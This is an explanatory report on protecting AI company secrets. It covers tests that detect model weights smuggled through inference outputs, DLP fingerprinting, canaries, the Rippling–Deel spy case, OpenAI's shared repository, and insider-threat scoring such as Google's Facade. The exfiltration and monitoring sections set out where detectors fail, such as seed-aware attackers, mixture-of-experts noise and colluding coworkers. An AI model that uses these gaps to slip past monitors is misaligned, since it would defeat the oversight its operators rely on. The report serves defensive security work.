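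Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests from real conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. These figures assume the thief sends as much as the check would accept, and they expect real thefts to be slower.

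The false positive rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 0.01, but the introduction gives it as 0.01 percent, which is a hundred times lower. A company that checks a billion tokens a day would wrongly flag up to 10 million of them at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Analysts couldn't review either number by hand, so the company has to combine the flags, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to its security team.

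The method's guarantee also depends on the verification server and the logs being trustworthy, and on nobody being able to predict which answers the server will check. An insider who runs both the answering servers and the verification server could defeat it, so different people should control them. The method does not cover data carried out of the building on a drive or sent by any route other than the answers. Unless a company holds back answers until they pass the check, the method detects hidden data only after it has left. It will also flag ordinary software faults, which makes its false alarms more useful than most.

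### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any single answer to justify an alarm. But if the company runs a test after every answer for a year, at least one false alarm is almost certain, even if each test rarely raises one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses both problems with a test that adds up evidence across answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

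The test works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows after each answer that contains a suspicious mismatch and shrinks after each answer that doesn't. Whether a mismatch counts as suspicious depends on how close the scores of the top two tokens were, since rounding easily explains a mismatch when they were nearly tied but not when one was well ahead. The test keeps a separate stake for each of seven definitions of a suspicious mismatch, ranging from any mismatch to only those hardest to explain by rounding, and averages the seven stakes.

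Suppose 10 percent of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. At the largest bet the test allows, such an answer multiplies the stake by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is exactly 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring the honest rate, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1 percent or less. The limit holds only while the requests, the model and the serving software stay like those used to measure that rate, so a company would have to measure it again after each software change.

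Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the test on four open models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. When the attacker did not know the seed, the test raised an alarm on every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised one on honest traffic. For comparison, they turned the 2025 paper's classification of tokens into an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token. That alarm went off on nearly every honest stream and missed every attack in which the attacker did not know the seed. The comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed using their classification that way. The result also doesn't affect their limit on how much a thief can send.

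The results varied much more when the attacker knew the seed. The table shows some of them, with how long it would take to send a terabyte at each rate if the attacker could use a trillion tokens a day.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams with an alarm within 250 answers | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% | 224 days |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% | 310 days |
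| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 777 days |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% | 172 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | 263 days |

The test caught a leak of 0.0258 bits per token on one model but missed a faster leak of 0.0304 on another. It did badly on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are mixture-of-experts models and use only part of their network for each token. These two produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including more of the kind that rounding doesn't easily explain, which helped hide the attack. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

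The experiment's small size may explain some of the misses. The test measured honest behavior on only 125 answers per model and, as a precaution, used the highest mismatch rate consistent with them. This assumed rate can be as high as 5.6 percent even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred in those answers. With 12,500 answers, which an AI company could easily collect, the figure would be about 0.06 percent, leaving an attacker far less room. Monitoring more than 250 answers would also help, but only where the attack produces suspicious mismatches at more than the assumed rate.

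A company can also try to keep the seed from the software an attacker is most likely to control, for instance by choosing the tokens on a separate, isolated machine. Without the seed, the attacker would be in the situation that the test detects within a few answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if someone took over the whole server, and it would be unwise for a company to do so.

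### What 0.03 bits per token amounts to

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 0.03 bits per token takes about 267 trillion tokens. At a billion tokens a day, that would take about 730 years, which is a comfortable margin. At a trillion tokens a day, it would take about 267 days, and a leading model can still be valuable after nine months. The same check therefore protects a large AI company less than a small one.

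The second figure also assumes that the thief controls every server and can collect every answer. An accomplice posing as a customer would have to request those 267 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of a dollar per million, they would cost $267 million, more than three times the reported cost of training GPT-4. A customer that large would also attract attention, so most thieves would do better to spend the money on bribing an engineer.

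Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the same rate is fast enough to exfiltrate anything small. The two megabytes of training code in the earlier example would need 533 million tokens, or about 13 hours at a billion tokens a day. A 256-bit encryption key would need fewer than 9,000 tokens, about as many as a customer might receive during an afternoon of spreadsheet help.

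## Controlling how source code and documents can leave

Source code and documents are far smaller than model weights, so limits on how much data can leave do little to protect them, and a company needs DLP software to check what is leaving. Weights seldom need to leave their servers, but engineers send code to colleagues for review and publish some of it on purpose. The valuable part of the code may also be a single idea, which is harder to recognize than a file.

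### How DLP recognizes content

The simplest rule matches a pattern, such as a project's code name or the format of an API key (a password that programs use to log in to a service). Patterns are quick to write and run. But *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) points out that whether a string formatted like a key is a live key or a made-up example depends on the surrounding text, which a pattern ignores.

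Exact matching recognizes known files by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from a file's whole contents. The company hashes each sensitive file, and the DLP software hashes each outgoing file and checks for a match. False matches are very rare. However, engineers change their code every day, and changing even one character changes the hash, so the edited file no longer matches.

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "restricted" that an employee or a program attaches to a document. DLP software can then block every restricted file without reading its contents. But the label doesn't carry over when someone pastes a paragraph from the document into a chat message. Source files are also hard to label because they are plain text, so the label can only go in a comment, which anyone can delete.

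A classifier trained on examples of sensitive and ordinary documents can flag a new document that nobody has registered or labeled. It is weaker at recognizing an AI company's secret training code, because that code looks much like the training code that universities and other companies publish and may differ from it by only one line.

### Fingerprinting four lines of code

Fingerprinting can recognize part of a file or an edited version of it. The four lines below train a model while steadily lowering its learning rate to a minimum.

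```
for step in range(total):
    rate = peak * (1 - step / total)
    if rate < floor: rate = floor
    train(model, rate)
```

The software splits the code into 33 tokens (words, numbers and symbols) and takes every run of five, which gives 29 overlapping fragments. The first is `for step in range (` and the second is `step in range ( total`. The software hashes each fragment to a number and stores the 29 numbers. When a file is about to leave, it hashes that file's fragments in the same way and counts how many of the stored numbers appear.

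*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003), a paper on detecting copied text, describes replacing all variable names with the same letter as a common first step for code. In the table's right-hand column, every name the programmer chose becomes V.

| Change to the code | Fragments that survive, names kept | Fragments that survive, names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `peak` | 24 of 29 (83%) | 29 of 29 (100%) |
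| Add a line, `print(rate)`, before the last | 25 of 29 (86%) | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Rename `rate` throughout | 13 of 29 (45%) | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| All three changes | 9 of 29 (31%) | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Rewrite the code as shown below | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |

One changed token can break at most five fragments, because it belongs to at most five. Light editing therefore leaves plenty to match, especially after the software has replaced the names. The rewritten version does the same job in a different way:

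```
i = 0
while i < n:
    fit(net, max(low, top - top * i / n))
    i += 1
```

This version shares only one fragment with the original, `V < V : V`, which is a comparison followed by a line that starts with a name. That pattern also occurs in many unrelated programs. A competent engineer could write this version in a few minutes, and a language model in seconds. Someone who remembers "lower the rate in a straight line, but never below a minimum" can leave with the whole method without copying any code.

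Storing a hash of every fragment of a large codebase would take a lot of space, so Schleimer and colleagues keep only the smallest hash in each window of consecutive hashes. With five-token fragments and windows of four hashes, their method always finds any copied run of eight tokens while storing about 40 percent of the hashes. They report that in a plagiarism checker for programming assignments, false matches seemed not to occur and the rare misses came from software bugs or user error. However, they counted only overlooked copied text as a miss, so this result doesn't cover successful paraphrases.

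Commercial fingerprinting can be much more limited. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a feature designed for standard forms, such as patent templates. An organization can create only about 100 fingerprints, and the feature can't check password-protected files, files that contain only images or files over 4 megabytes. An administrator chooses how much of the text must match, from 30 to 90 percent. If these thresholds applied to the example above, with names kept, a 30 percent rule would barely catch the version with all three changes and an 80 percent rule would miss it. A lower threshold also flags more files by mistake.

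### What the error rates show

Independent error rates for DLP products in everyday use are hard to find. Microsoft states that its high-confidence setting gives the fewest false positives and the most missed files, but gives no numbers. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study to put false positives from rule-based DLP at more than 40 percent, but does not specify what the percentage refers to. A rate of 40 percent would be fairly good if it meant the share of alerts that were false, but if it meant the share of harmless messages that were flagged, a company whose staff send a million harmless messages a day would get about 400,000 false alarms.

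Academic tests measure both the share of confidential documents a tool catches and the share of other documents it wrongly flags. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013), for instance, tested fingerprinting this way on two datasets. Results on a prepared dataset may not carry over to a company's daily traffic.

The most detailed recent figures come from Park and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, who tested their own system, PolicyGuard. It uses a language model to check each prompt against a 106-line policy in plain English before the prompt reaches an AI coding assistant. The model then allows the prompt, blocks it or holds it for review. On 927 prompts created for the test, it stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive ones (96.5 percent) and 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3 percent). With a one-line instruction instead of the policy, the same model stopped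 only 60 percent of the sensitive prompts.

These results depend heavily on the model. The paper's abstract reports 86.4 to 96.5 percent for four models, but its results also include one that stopped only 64.1 percent and wrongly flagged 14.7 percent of harmless prompts. The test is also easier than the problem an AI company faces. Its sensitive prompts contained passwords, personal data, confidential business information (often marked as such) or attempts to manipulate the classifier. Recognizing an unmarked training method would probably be much harder. If 5,000 staff each sent 100 harmless prompts a day, even a 3 percent error rate would mean the system wrongly stopped 15,000 of them daily.

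### Recording, warning or blocking

DLP software can act wherever a file or text leaves the employer's control. Microsoft advertises a product that covers devices, browsers, networks and outside AI apps. At each point, the employer chooses whether to record the event, warn the person or block the transfer.

Only blocking can stop both mistakes and theft, but every false positive interrupts someone's work. A warning is less disruptive and stops many mistakes, because a person who has mistyped an address will usually correct it. It won't stop a thief, and it shows them that the software has recognized the file. Silent recording avoids alerting or interrupting anyone, but the file has gone by the time an analyst reads the log. Microsoft's software also lets a company allow employees to override a warning by giving a business reason. That seems a good compromise for uncertain matches, since an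 honest employee loses only a few seconds and a dishonest one has to put a false explanation in writing.

The table lists suggested defaults for an AI company. They are strictest where the destination alone makes a transfer suspicious, because software can check a destination much more reliably than it can recognize an idea.

| Exit | What DLP software can check | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
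| Laptop or phone | Files before encryption, copies to USB drives, printing | Block USB drives and record printing |
| Browser | Uploads and pasted text | Block personal file-sharing sites and warn on unfamiliar ones |
| Email | Text, attachments and recipients | Block fingerprinted files to personal addresses and warn on weaker matches |
| Cloud storage | Contents and sharing settings | Block public links to restricted folders |
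| Code hosting | Contents and destination of each upload | Block uploads to repositories outside the company, except for approved open-source projects |
| Outside AI assistants | Prompts and attachments sent from company devices | Block unapproved services and record use of approved ones |

Rules on outgoing uploads don't protect the code-hosting service itself. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that outside researchers used Claude to get into an OpenAI repository on GitHub in September 2026. They didn't need to send anything past an employee's browser or laptop.

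### Outside AI assistants

An engineer who pastes code into an outside chatbot to find a bug is sending that code to another company, and the transfer looks the same as a deliberate leak. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) reports that Samsung employees pasted semiconductor source code and other company material into ChatGPT in March 2023, and that Samsung responded by banning generative AI services company-wide.

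Estimates of how common this is differ widely. The same paper cites the security company Cyberhaven, which monitored 7 million workers and classed 34.8 percent of the data they sent to AI tools as sensitive. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (Belozerov et al., 2025) cites another security company, Harmonic Security, which found private data in 8.5 percent of prompts at 12 companies. The first figure is a share of data and the second is a share of prompts, so a few long documents could explain much of the gap. Both companies sell software to deal with the problem, and each decided for itself what was sensitive.

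Companies other than the recipient may also see the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI coding tools, warns that weaknesses in these services can expose one customer's code to others through ordinary answers, which may not trigger access controls. Belozerov et al. recommend running a model on the company's own machines or renting one that the vendor keeps separate from other customers. An AI company can do this more easily than most because its staff can use its own models, so it gives up less by blocking competitors' assistants.

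Recorded prompts to an approved AI assistant can serve as evidence. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes a lawsuit in which the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that a senior engineer used a Claude account Dorsia paid for to plan his move to a rival. He allegedly ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information.

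AI tools can also record conversations that nobody has written down. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* reports on another suit, in which an advisory firm alleges that an employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved note-taking app before leaving for a competitor. Document fingerprints wouldn't help, because there was no file to match until the app created one. The firm could block the app on work laptops, but not on employees' personal phones.

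### Canaries and traceable copies

A company might plant a canary, such as a folder that appears to describe a new training method or a password that opens nothing, and raise an alert when anyone uses it. This doesn't depend on recognizing content as it leaves. Even one use is worth investigating, though false alarms still happen, often because indexing or backup software opens everything it finds. An employee's AI agent might also open the folder while looking for something else.

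Traceable copies help identify the source of a leaked document. The company gives each reader a slightly different version, for example by writing "began" in some copies and "started" in others. Thirteen such choices give 8,192 combinations, enough to give each of 5,000 employees a unique copy. If a leaked excerpt includes only five of the choices, they narrow the list to about 156 people. Unlike invisible characters, differences in wording survive a photograph or retyping, but not a paraphrase. The method hardly works for shared code, because engineers who work on the same file need identical copies.

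Rippling's lawsuit against Deel, a rival payroll software company, shows how a canary can work, although Deel disputes the story. FindLaw recounts that in February 2025 a reporter told Rippling about internal Slack messages found in data from Deel. Rippling worked out which search terms would have produced the messages, and its logs led to a payroll compliance manager in Dublin. Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025) alleges that he made more than 6,000 Slack searches over four months, or about 50 a day, and searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day.

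Rippling had already identified a suspect from its search logs, and it used a canary to find out whom he was working for. It wrote a letter that mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that the channel's messages would interest Deel. The channel existed, but nobody had ever used it. Rippling sent the letter to only three people: Deel's chairman, its head of US legal and its outside lawyer. Within hours, according to Rippling, the employee searched for the channel for the first time.

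If Rippling's account is accurate, this is strong evidence that he got the name from one of the three recipients or someone they told. The search doesn't show which of them passed it on. Rippling also has to rule out a leak by its own staff who knew about the trap.

*The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets* (Morse, 2025) reports that the employee, Keith O'Brien, later said in an affidavit that Deel had paid him to spy. Deel denies Rippling's claims. It called the affidavit "replete with falsehoods" and said it was made under "extreme duress" (Claims Journal, 2025), and it has argued that O'Brien was a whistleblower. *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a federal judge found the allegations sufficient for the case to proceed. In September 2026 the judge also refused to bar O'Brien's testimony, according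 to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026). Neither ruling decides whether the allegations are true.

Daily Journal's *Deel seeks sanctions over Rippling's 'honeypot' spy trap* (2026) reports Deel's argument that Rippling's general counsel broke professional conduct rules for lawyers by sending a deliberately misleading letter to set the trap. Planting a file inside a company's own systems wouldn't raise quite the same issue, because nobody has to write to an opponent. A company that wants to send bait to outsiders should get legal advice first, and probably shouldn't have its lawyer sign the letter.

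### OpenAI's shared repository

All these controls work better when few people can read a secret. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which AsiaOne also published, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it stored most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

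Open access lets an engineer trace a fault through another team's code, or reuse that code, without waiting for permission. But it also gives a foreign government more people to recruit and makes theft harder to spot. If every engineer routinely downloads the same repository, a thief's download looks like everyone else's in the logs. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, Reuters notes, but AI agents can now search that much material.

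Critics inside OpenAI argued that its controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. They raised their concerns with top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) also reports that when two employees worried about the security of model testing, executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates.

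OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or critical details of its models, such as the weights. One of Reuters' sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI said it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states, and that its recent actions show the program is working.

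The criticism and the reply are largely compatible, since keeping the weights elsewhere doesn't protect training methods in the shared code. How serious this is depends on what remains in the shared repository, which outsiders can't judge. OpenAI seems to have accepted that its security needed improvement. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

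Separating the most sensitive projects and sharing the rest seems reasonable, but access requests take time. If they took each of 5,000 employees 15 minutes a week, the company would lose 1,250 hours a week, the working time of about 31 people. Preventing the theft of an important training method would justify that loss, but a team close to a release deadline will mostly notice the delay.

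## Scoring unusual staff behavior

An employee who reads a restricted document on screen sends nothing out, so a cap on outgoing data and DLP software have nothing to check. The file log still records the access. Behavioral analytics software can use such records to score each event, each user's activity for a day, or each person, and it passes the highest-scoring ones to analysts.

A company can sensibly base its alert threshold on its alert budget, the number of alerts its analysts can examine properly in a day. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026), which describes a login monitoring method developed at the bank Wells Fargo, sets the threshold this way. If a company scores 5,000 user-days and its analysts can examine 10, only the top 0.2 percent of scores should raise an alert. The scoring method therefore has to rank a thief above nearly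 everyone whose behavior is unusual for harmless reasons.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated condition is met, such as an account reading model weights without an approved request or someone using emergency access when there is no emergency. Rules work best for known acts with few innocent explanations, and an analyst can see immediately what triggered the alert.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's system for detecting insider threats, reports that rules aimed at specific known behavior work very well. But attackers' methods, internal systems and permissions change too quickly for anyone to maintain rules for everything. A rule that covers only staff who have resigned also misses a thief who plans to stay.

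Broad rules produce a lot of false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several methods on the same simulated company, with 200 people and 26 types of attack. The attacks included outside intrusions and malicious software as well as insiders, so the results are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how many thieves each would catch. A set of 29 patterns for known bad activity found 73 percent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Other rules used on-call schedules and device lists, and Canale suppressed them for people and machines that regularly set them off harmlessly. These rules found about half of the attacks within a limit of 10 false alarms a day.

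### Departures from a person's own average

Software can also compare an employee's activity with their own past activity. The usual score, called a z-score, is today's count of an action minus the employee's average, divided by the standard deviation (how much the count normally varies).

Suppose Dorota, the engineer from the earlier examples, opens 20 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. If she opens 60 files, she scores (60 − 20) / 5 = 8, which is worth an analyst's time. If she opens her usual 20 and one more to steal it, she scores (21 − 20) / 5 = 0.2. If her daily counts follow a bell curve, she scores at least that much on about 42 percent of days. No threshold can separate this theft from ordinary variation, because the score depends only on how many files she opened, not which ones. Kantchelian and colleagues reject volume counts because a theft can consist of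 a single chip design.

Volume scores are better suited to detecting bulk collection, and they work best when they compare activity with a narrow baseline. In Canale's simulation, 39 thefts showed up only as unusual volume in a single log. The software found 29 of them without adding false alarms when it used separate averages for each account, database table and hour of the day. When the averages weren't separated by hour, it raised alerts about nightly backups instead.

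The software can also score how rare a login detail, such as the application or laptop used, is for a person. Ghantasala and colleagues use −log((n + 1) / (N + K)), where N is the number of the person's recent logins, n is how many of them had a given value, such as a particular application, and K is the number of different values. If Dorota has 400 recent logins across 20 applications, an application she used 199 times scores 0.7 and one she has never used scores 6.0. This would catch a stranger using her account from an unfamiliar laptop, but it would also flag her whenever she tries a new application, as honest staff often do.

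Someone has to decide how far back the comparison goes. Ghantasala and colleagues use 14 days by default, while Microsoft says its Sentinel product uses between 10 days and six months. With a 14-day window, running a monthly report looks like new behavior every time. A six-month window avoids this but takes longer to adjust to an employee's new job.

If a thief is active during the window, the theft also becomes part of what counts as normal. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore leave flagged events out of the average until an analyst has cleared them, but thefts too small to flag are still included.

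New staff have no history to compare against, so Ghantasala and colleagues blend a person's own average with the average for their role. The person's own average gets a weight of n / (n + κ), where n is the number of events so far and κ is a number the company chooses. Suppose κ is 100, and a new engineer averages 60 files a day in a role where 20 is normal. After 25 events, her own average has a weight of one fifth, so the software compares her activity with a baseline of 28 files a day. After 300 events, the weight is three quarters and the baseline is 50.

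### Comparison with peers

Someone who has copied 200 files a day since joining looks normal against her own history. Comparing her with colleagues in the same role shows that her habit is unusual. It also prevents some false alarms, such as when a whole team downloads code before a release.

An ordinary average works badly for small groups because one extreme value distorts it. If nine colleagues open 12, 15, 18, 20, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 200 files, the last person raises both the average and the standard deviation so much that their own z-score is below 3. Nobody in a group of nine can score above 3 this way, however many files they open.

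Ghantasala and colleagues use medians instead. They subtract the group's median from the person's count and divide the difference by 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. The constant makes the score comparable to an ordinary z-score. Here the median is 20 files and the median distance is 5, so the person with 200 files scores 180 / 7.4, or about 24.

Choosing an employee's peer group is harder than calculating the score. An AI company may have only one person who negotiates chip purchases, and job titles are a poor guide to who works together. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes comparing each action with the person's own history, their peers and the whole organization. Microsoft's software updates the peer groups automatically. Canale did not test peer groups, so his results don't show how much such groups would reduce false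 alarms.

People can also be slightly unusual in several ways at once. An isolation forest, a common method for combining many measurements, repeatedly picks a measurement at random and splits the events at a random value until each event is alone. Unusual events take fewer splits, which gives them higher scores. In a sample of 256 events, one that takes 4 splits on average scores 0.76, while one that takes the typical 10 scores about 0.5.

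More elaborate scoring doesn't always help. Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their method, which uses an isolation forest, on real login records from Los Alamos that included staged attacks. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.73, while two simple methods scored 0.76. They don't claim that their method detects attacks better than existing ones.

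### Sequence models trained on normal activity

A sequence model uses the order of events. Searching for a project, opening its documents and then plugging in a USB drive may be more suspicious than doing the same things in another order on different days. The simplest version flags any event that rarely follows the two before it. In Canale's simulation, this found 81 percent of the attacks involving people's accounts, while comparing people with their own history found 57 percent. It was also the only method to find certain patterns, such as logins from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. But it raised about 14,000 false alarms a day across the company, because people often do ordinary things in a new order.

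In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) summarized each work session in 35 features, mostly event counts, and arranged each person's sessions in order over 501 days. They then trained a transformer to reproduce its input, using only data from innocent staff. The model should reproduce familiar activity well and unfamiliar activity badly, so the size of its errors can serve as an anomaly score.

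Suppose a session has 22 file openings, 1 upload and 6 USB copies, and the model reproduces it as 20, 2 and 0. The average squared error is (4 + 1 + 36) / 3, or about 13.7. Without the USB copies, it would be about 1.7. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin ran standard outlier detectors, including an isolation forest, on the errors to decide whom to flag.

In tests on the CERT dataset, a set of simulated workplace logs, the method with the isolation forest found 173 of 174 malicious users and wrongly flagged 12 of 210 innocent ones, or 5.7 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 285 people at a company of 5,000. The innocent staff in the simulation are probably more predictable than real staff.

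Much of the benefit seems to have come from putting the sessions in order. Given the counts as a plain table, an autoencoder, a simpler network also trained to reproduce its input, found 130 malicious users and flagged 50 innocent ones. With the sessions in order, it found 165 and wrongly flagged only 3. That result may be better than the transformer's for a company with few analysts.

Other research on the same data raises doubts about how much the order of events matters. *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* (2026) found that malicious activity in the CERT dataset falls on a few unusual days, and that adding up the most extreme scores can find it without modeling sequences. *MV-Gate* (2026) argues that models of log sequences capture what happened but are insensitive to whether it happened abnormally often. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's model partly avoids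 this problem because its inputs include counts.

A flagged sequence can also leave analysts with a lot of work. *RMSL* (2025) points out that one sequence may contain hundreds or thousands of actions, and that most research doesn't identify which of them are suspicious. An analyst who learns only that something in Dorota's past 17 months was odd will have trouble knowing what to ask her.

### Combining weak signals

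The table shows Canale's results from using four of his methods separately, and from combining rules with comparisons to each account's own history.

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns for known bad activity | 73% | 4,640 |
| Comparison with own history | 56% | 317 |
| Isolation forest | 36% | 270 |
| Order of events | 58% | 14,000 |
| Rules and own history, combined | 62% | 30 |

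The combined method keeps a running risk score for each person, device or service. Each new signal with weight w changes the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so several weak signals can add up to an alert. The weight is the signal's own score divided by 1 + f/10, where f is how many times a day that kind of signal occurs across the company. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its kind occurs twice a day, but only 0.1 if it occurs 70 times. Two of the rare signals raise the risk from zero to 0.89, above the alert threshold of 0.7, while two of the common ones raise it to only 0.19.

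Most of the improvement came from discounting common signals. With a milder discount, the method found as many attacks but raised 290 false alarms a day instead of 30. A company that already has rules can add this discount easily, since it only has to count how often each rule goes off.

The risk halves every six hours, so the method suits attacks that unfold within a day or so. When Canale lengthened the half-life from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120. Detecting a theft spread over months therefore requires another method, such as the running total of outgoing data described earlier.

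### How Facade scores a single access

Google has used Facade since 2018, and Kantchelian and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Facade scores each access to a document, database table or internal web service by how well the person and the resource fit together. One stolen file can therefore stand out even on a day when the employee opened the usual number of files.

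One neural network represents the employee's context, meaning their job and the people they work with. It receives their job family, their approximate length of service and four weighted lists of colleagues:

- People they meet, with more weight for frequent and small meetings. Facade ignores meetings marked private.
- People whose code they review or who review theirs, with more weight for frequent and recent reviews.
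- People with the same manager, and at half the weight, people who share only their manager's manager.
- People in the same cost center, which shows the broad area of the business.

Another network represents a resource by its past users. If Dorota made six of the ten past accesses to a document, Ben three and Chen one, the network receives their usernames with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It doesn't use the document's contents, so Facade can score a document without reading it. It also doesn't use what the person did, so a brief look and a download receive the same score. Facade doesn't score the first access to a new document, which has no past users.

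Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training places people close to the resources they would normally use. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

f(a, c) = d_cos(E_A(a), E_C(c)) = 1 − (E_A(a) · E_C(c)) / (‖E_A(a)‖ ‖E_C(c)‖)

Here c is the employee's context, a is the resource being accessed, and E_C and E_A are the networks that produce their embeddings. The distance depends on the angle between the embeddings and, in Facade, runs from 0, when they point the same way, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

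Real embeddings have many numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose Dorota's context is (0.96, 0.28). Her team's notes on training are at (0.8, 0.6), and a chip design that only hardware engineers use is at (0, 1). All three have length 1, so the score is 1 minus the sum of the products. The notes score 1 − (0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6), or 0.06. The chip design scores 1 − 0.28, or 0.72. Scoring by volume would have added 0.2 to her score for opening either one.

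### Training without examples of attacks

Companies have few known thefts to learn from, and the next thief may act differently. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore train Facade on ordinary logs and create the anomalies themselves, which they call positive sampling.

Suppose the logs show that Dorota opened the training notes and that Ben, an accountant, opened a payroll table. Facade labels these real pairs as normal. It then pairs Dorota with the payroll table and Ben with the training notes, and labels these swapped pairs as anomalous. Training moves the embeddings within each real pair closer together and those within each swapped pair further apart. Google uses ten swapped pairs for each real one.

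Some swaps produce a perfectly reasonable pair, for instance when two members of the same team exchange documents. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the best possible model still ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Lift is how often a context, such as an employee's job, and a resource occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose people with a particular job make 2 percent of all accesses, and a folder receives 1 percent of them. By chance, 0.02 percent of accesses would combine the two. If the logs show 0.4 percent, the lift is 20 and the anomaly score is low. If they show 0.001 percent, the lift is 0.05 and the score is high. Unlike scoring by rarity alone, this method doesn't treat a folder as suspicious just because few people use it, or a person as suspicious just because their job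 is unusual.

The method assumes that nearly all past activity was innocent. It can also fail if the model learns to recognize swaps without learning who works on what. For example, if both networks received the username of the person who made the access, the model could detect swaps by comparing the names. It would do almost perfectly in training but score every real access as normal, including a theft. Kantchelian and colleagues keep such clues out of the inputs. When tuning the model, they also hold out half of the people and resources and test it on later events involving them.

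Training uses a year of logs, which Google first cuts from about 10 trillion actions to 10 billion. It keeps only one access per person per resource in each two-hour period, and drops resources that more than 2,000 people use in a day. Training then takes a few hours on a single H100 chip.

### From unusual events to a person worth investigating

Even a good model gives some harmless events high scores. Facade therefore discards a high-scoring event if enough other people with similar contexts accessed similar resources at around the same time, using the distances between embeddings to measure similarity. For example, if several engineers on one team suddenly open the same legal document, they probably have a common reason, such as a new contract.

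The assumption is that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one. However, Kantchelian et al. required only one similar coworker when they tuned the system, for speed. Two teammates who steal the same documents could then hide each other's accesses. A company that worries about collusion should require more similar coworkers and accept more false alarms.

Facade then scores everything a person did over seven days. It groups similar accesses into clusters, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds these up. In symbols, g(A, c) = Σ max f(a, c), with one maximum for each cluster of accesses in the set A.

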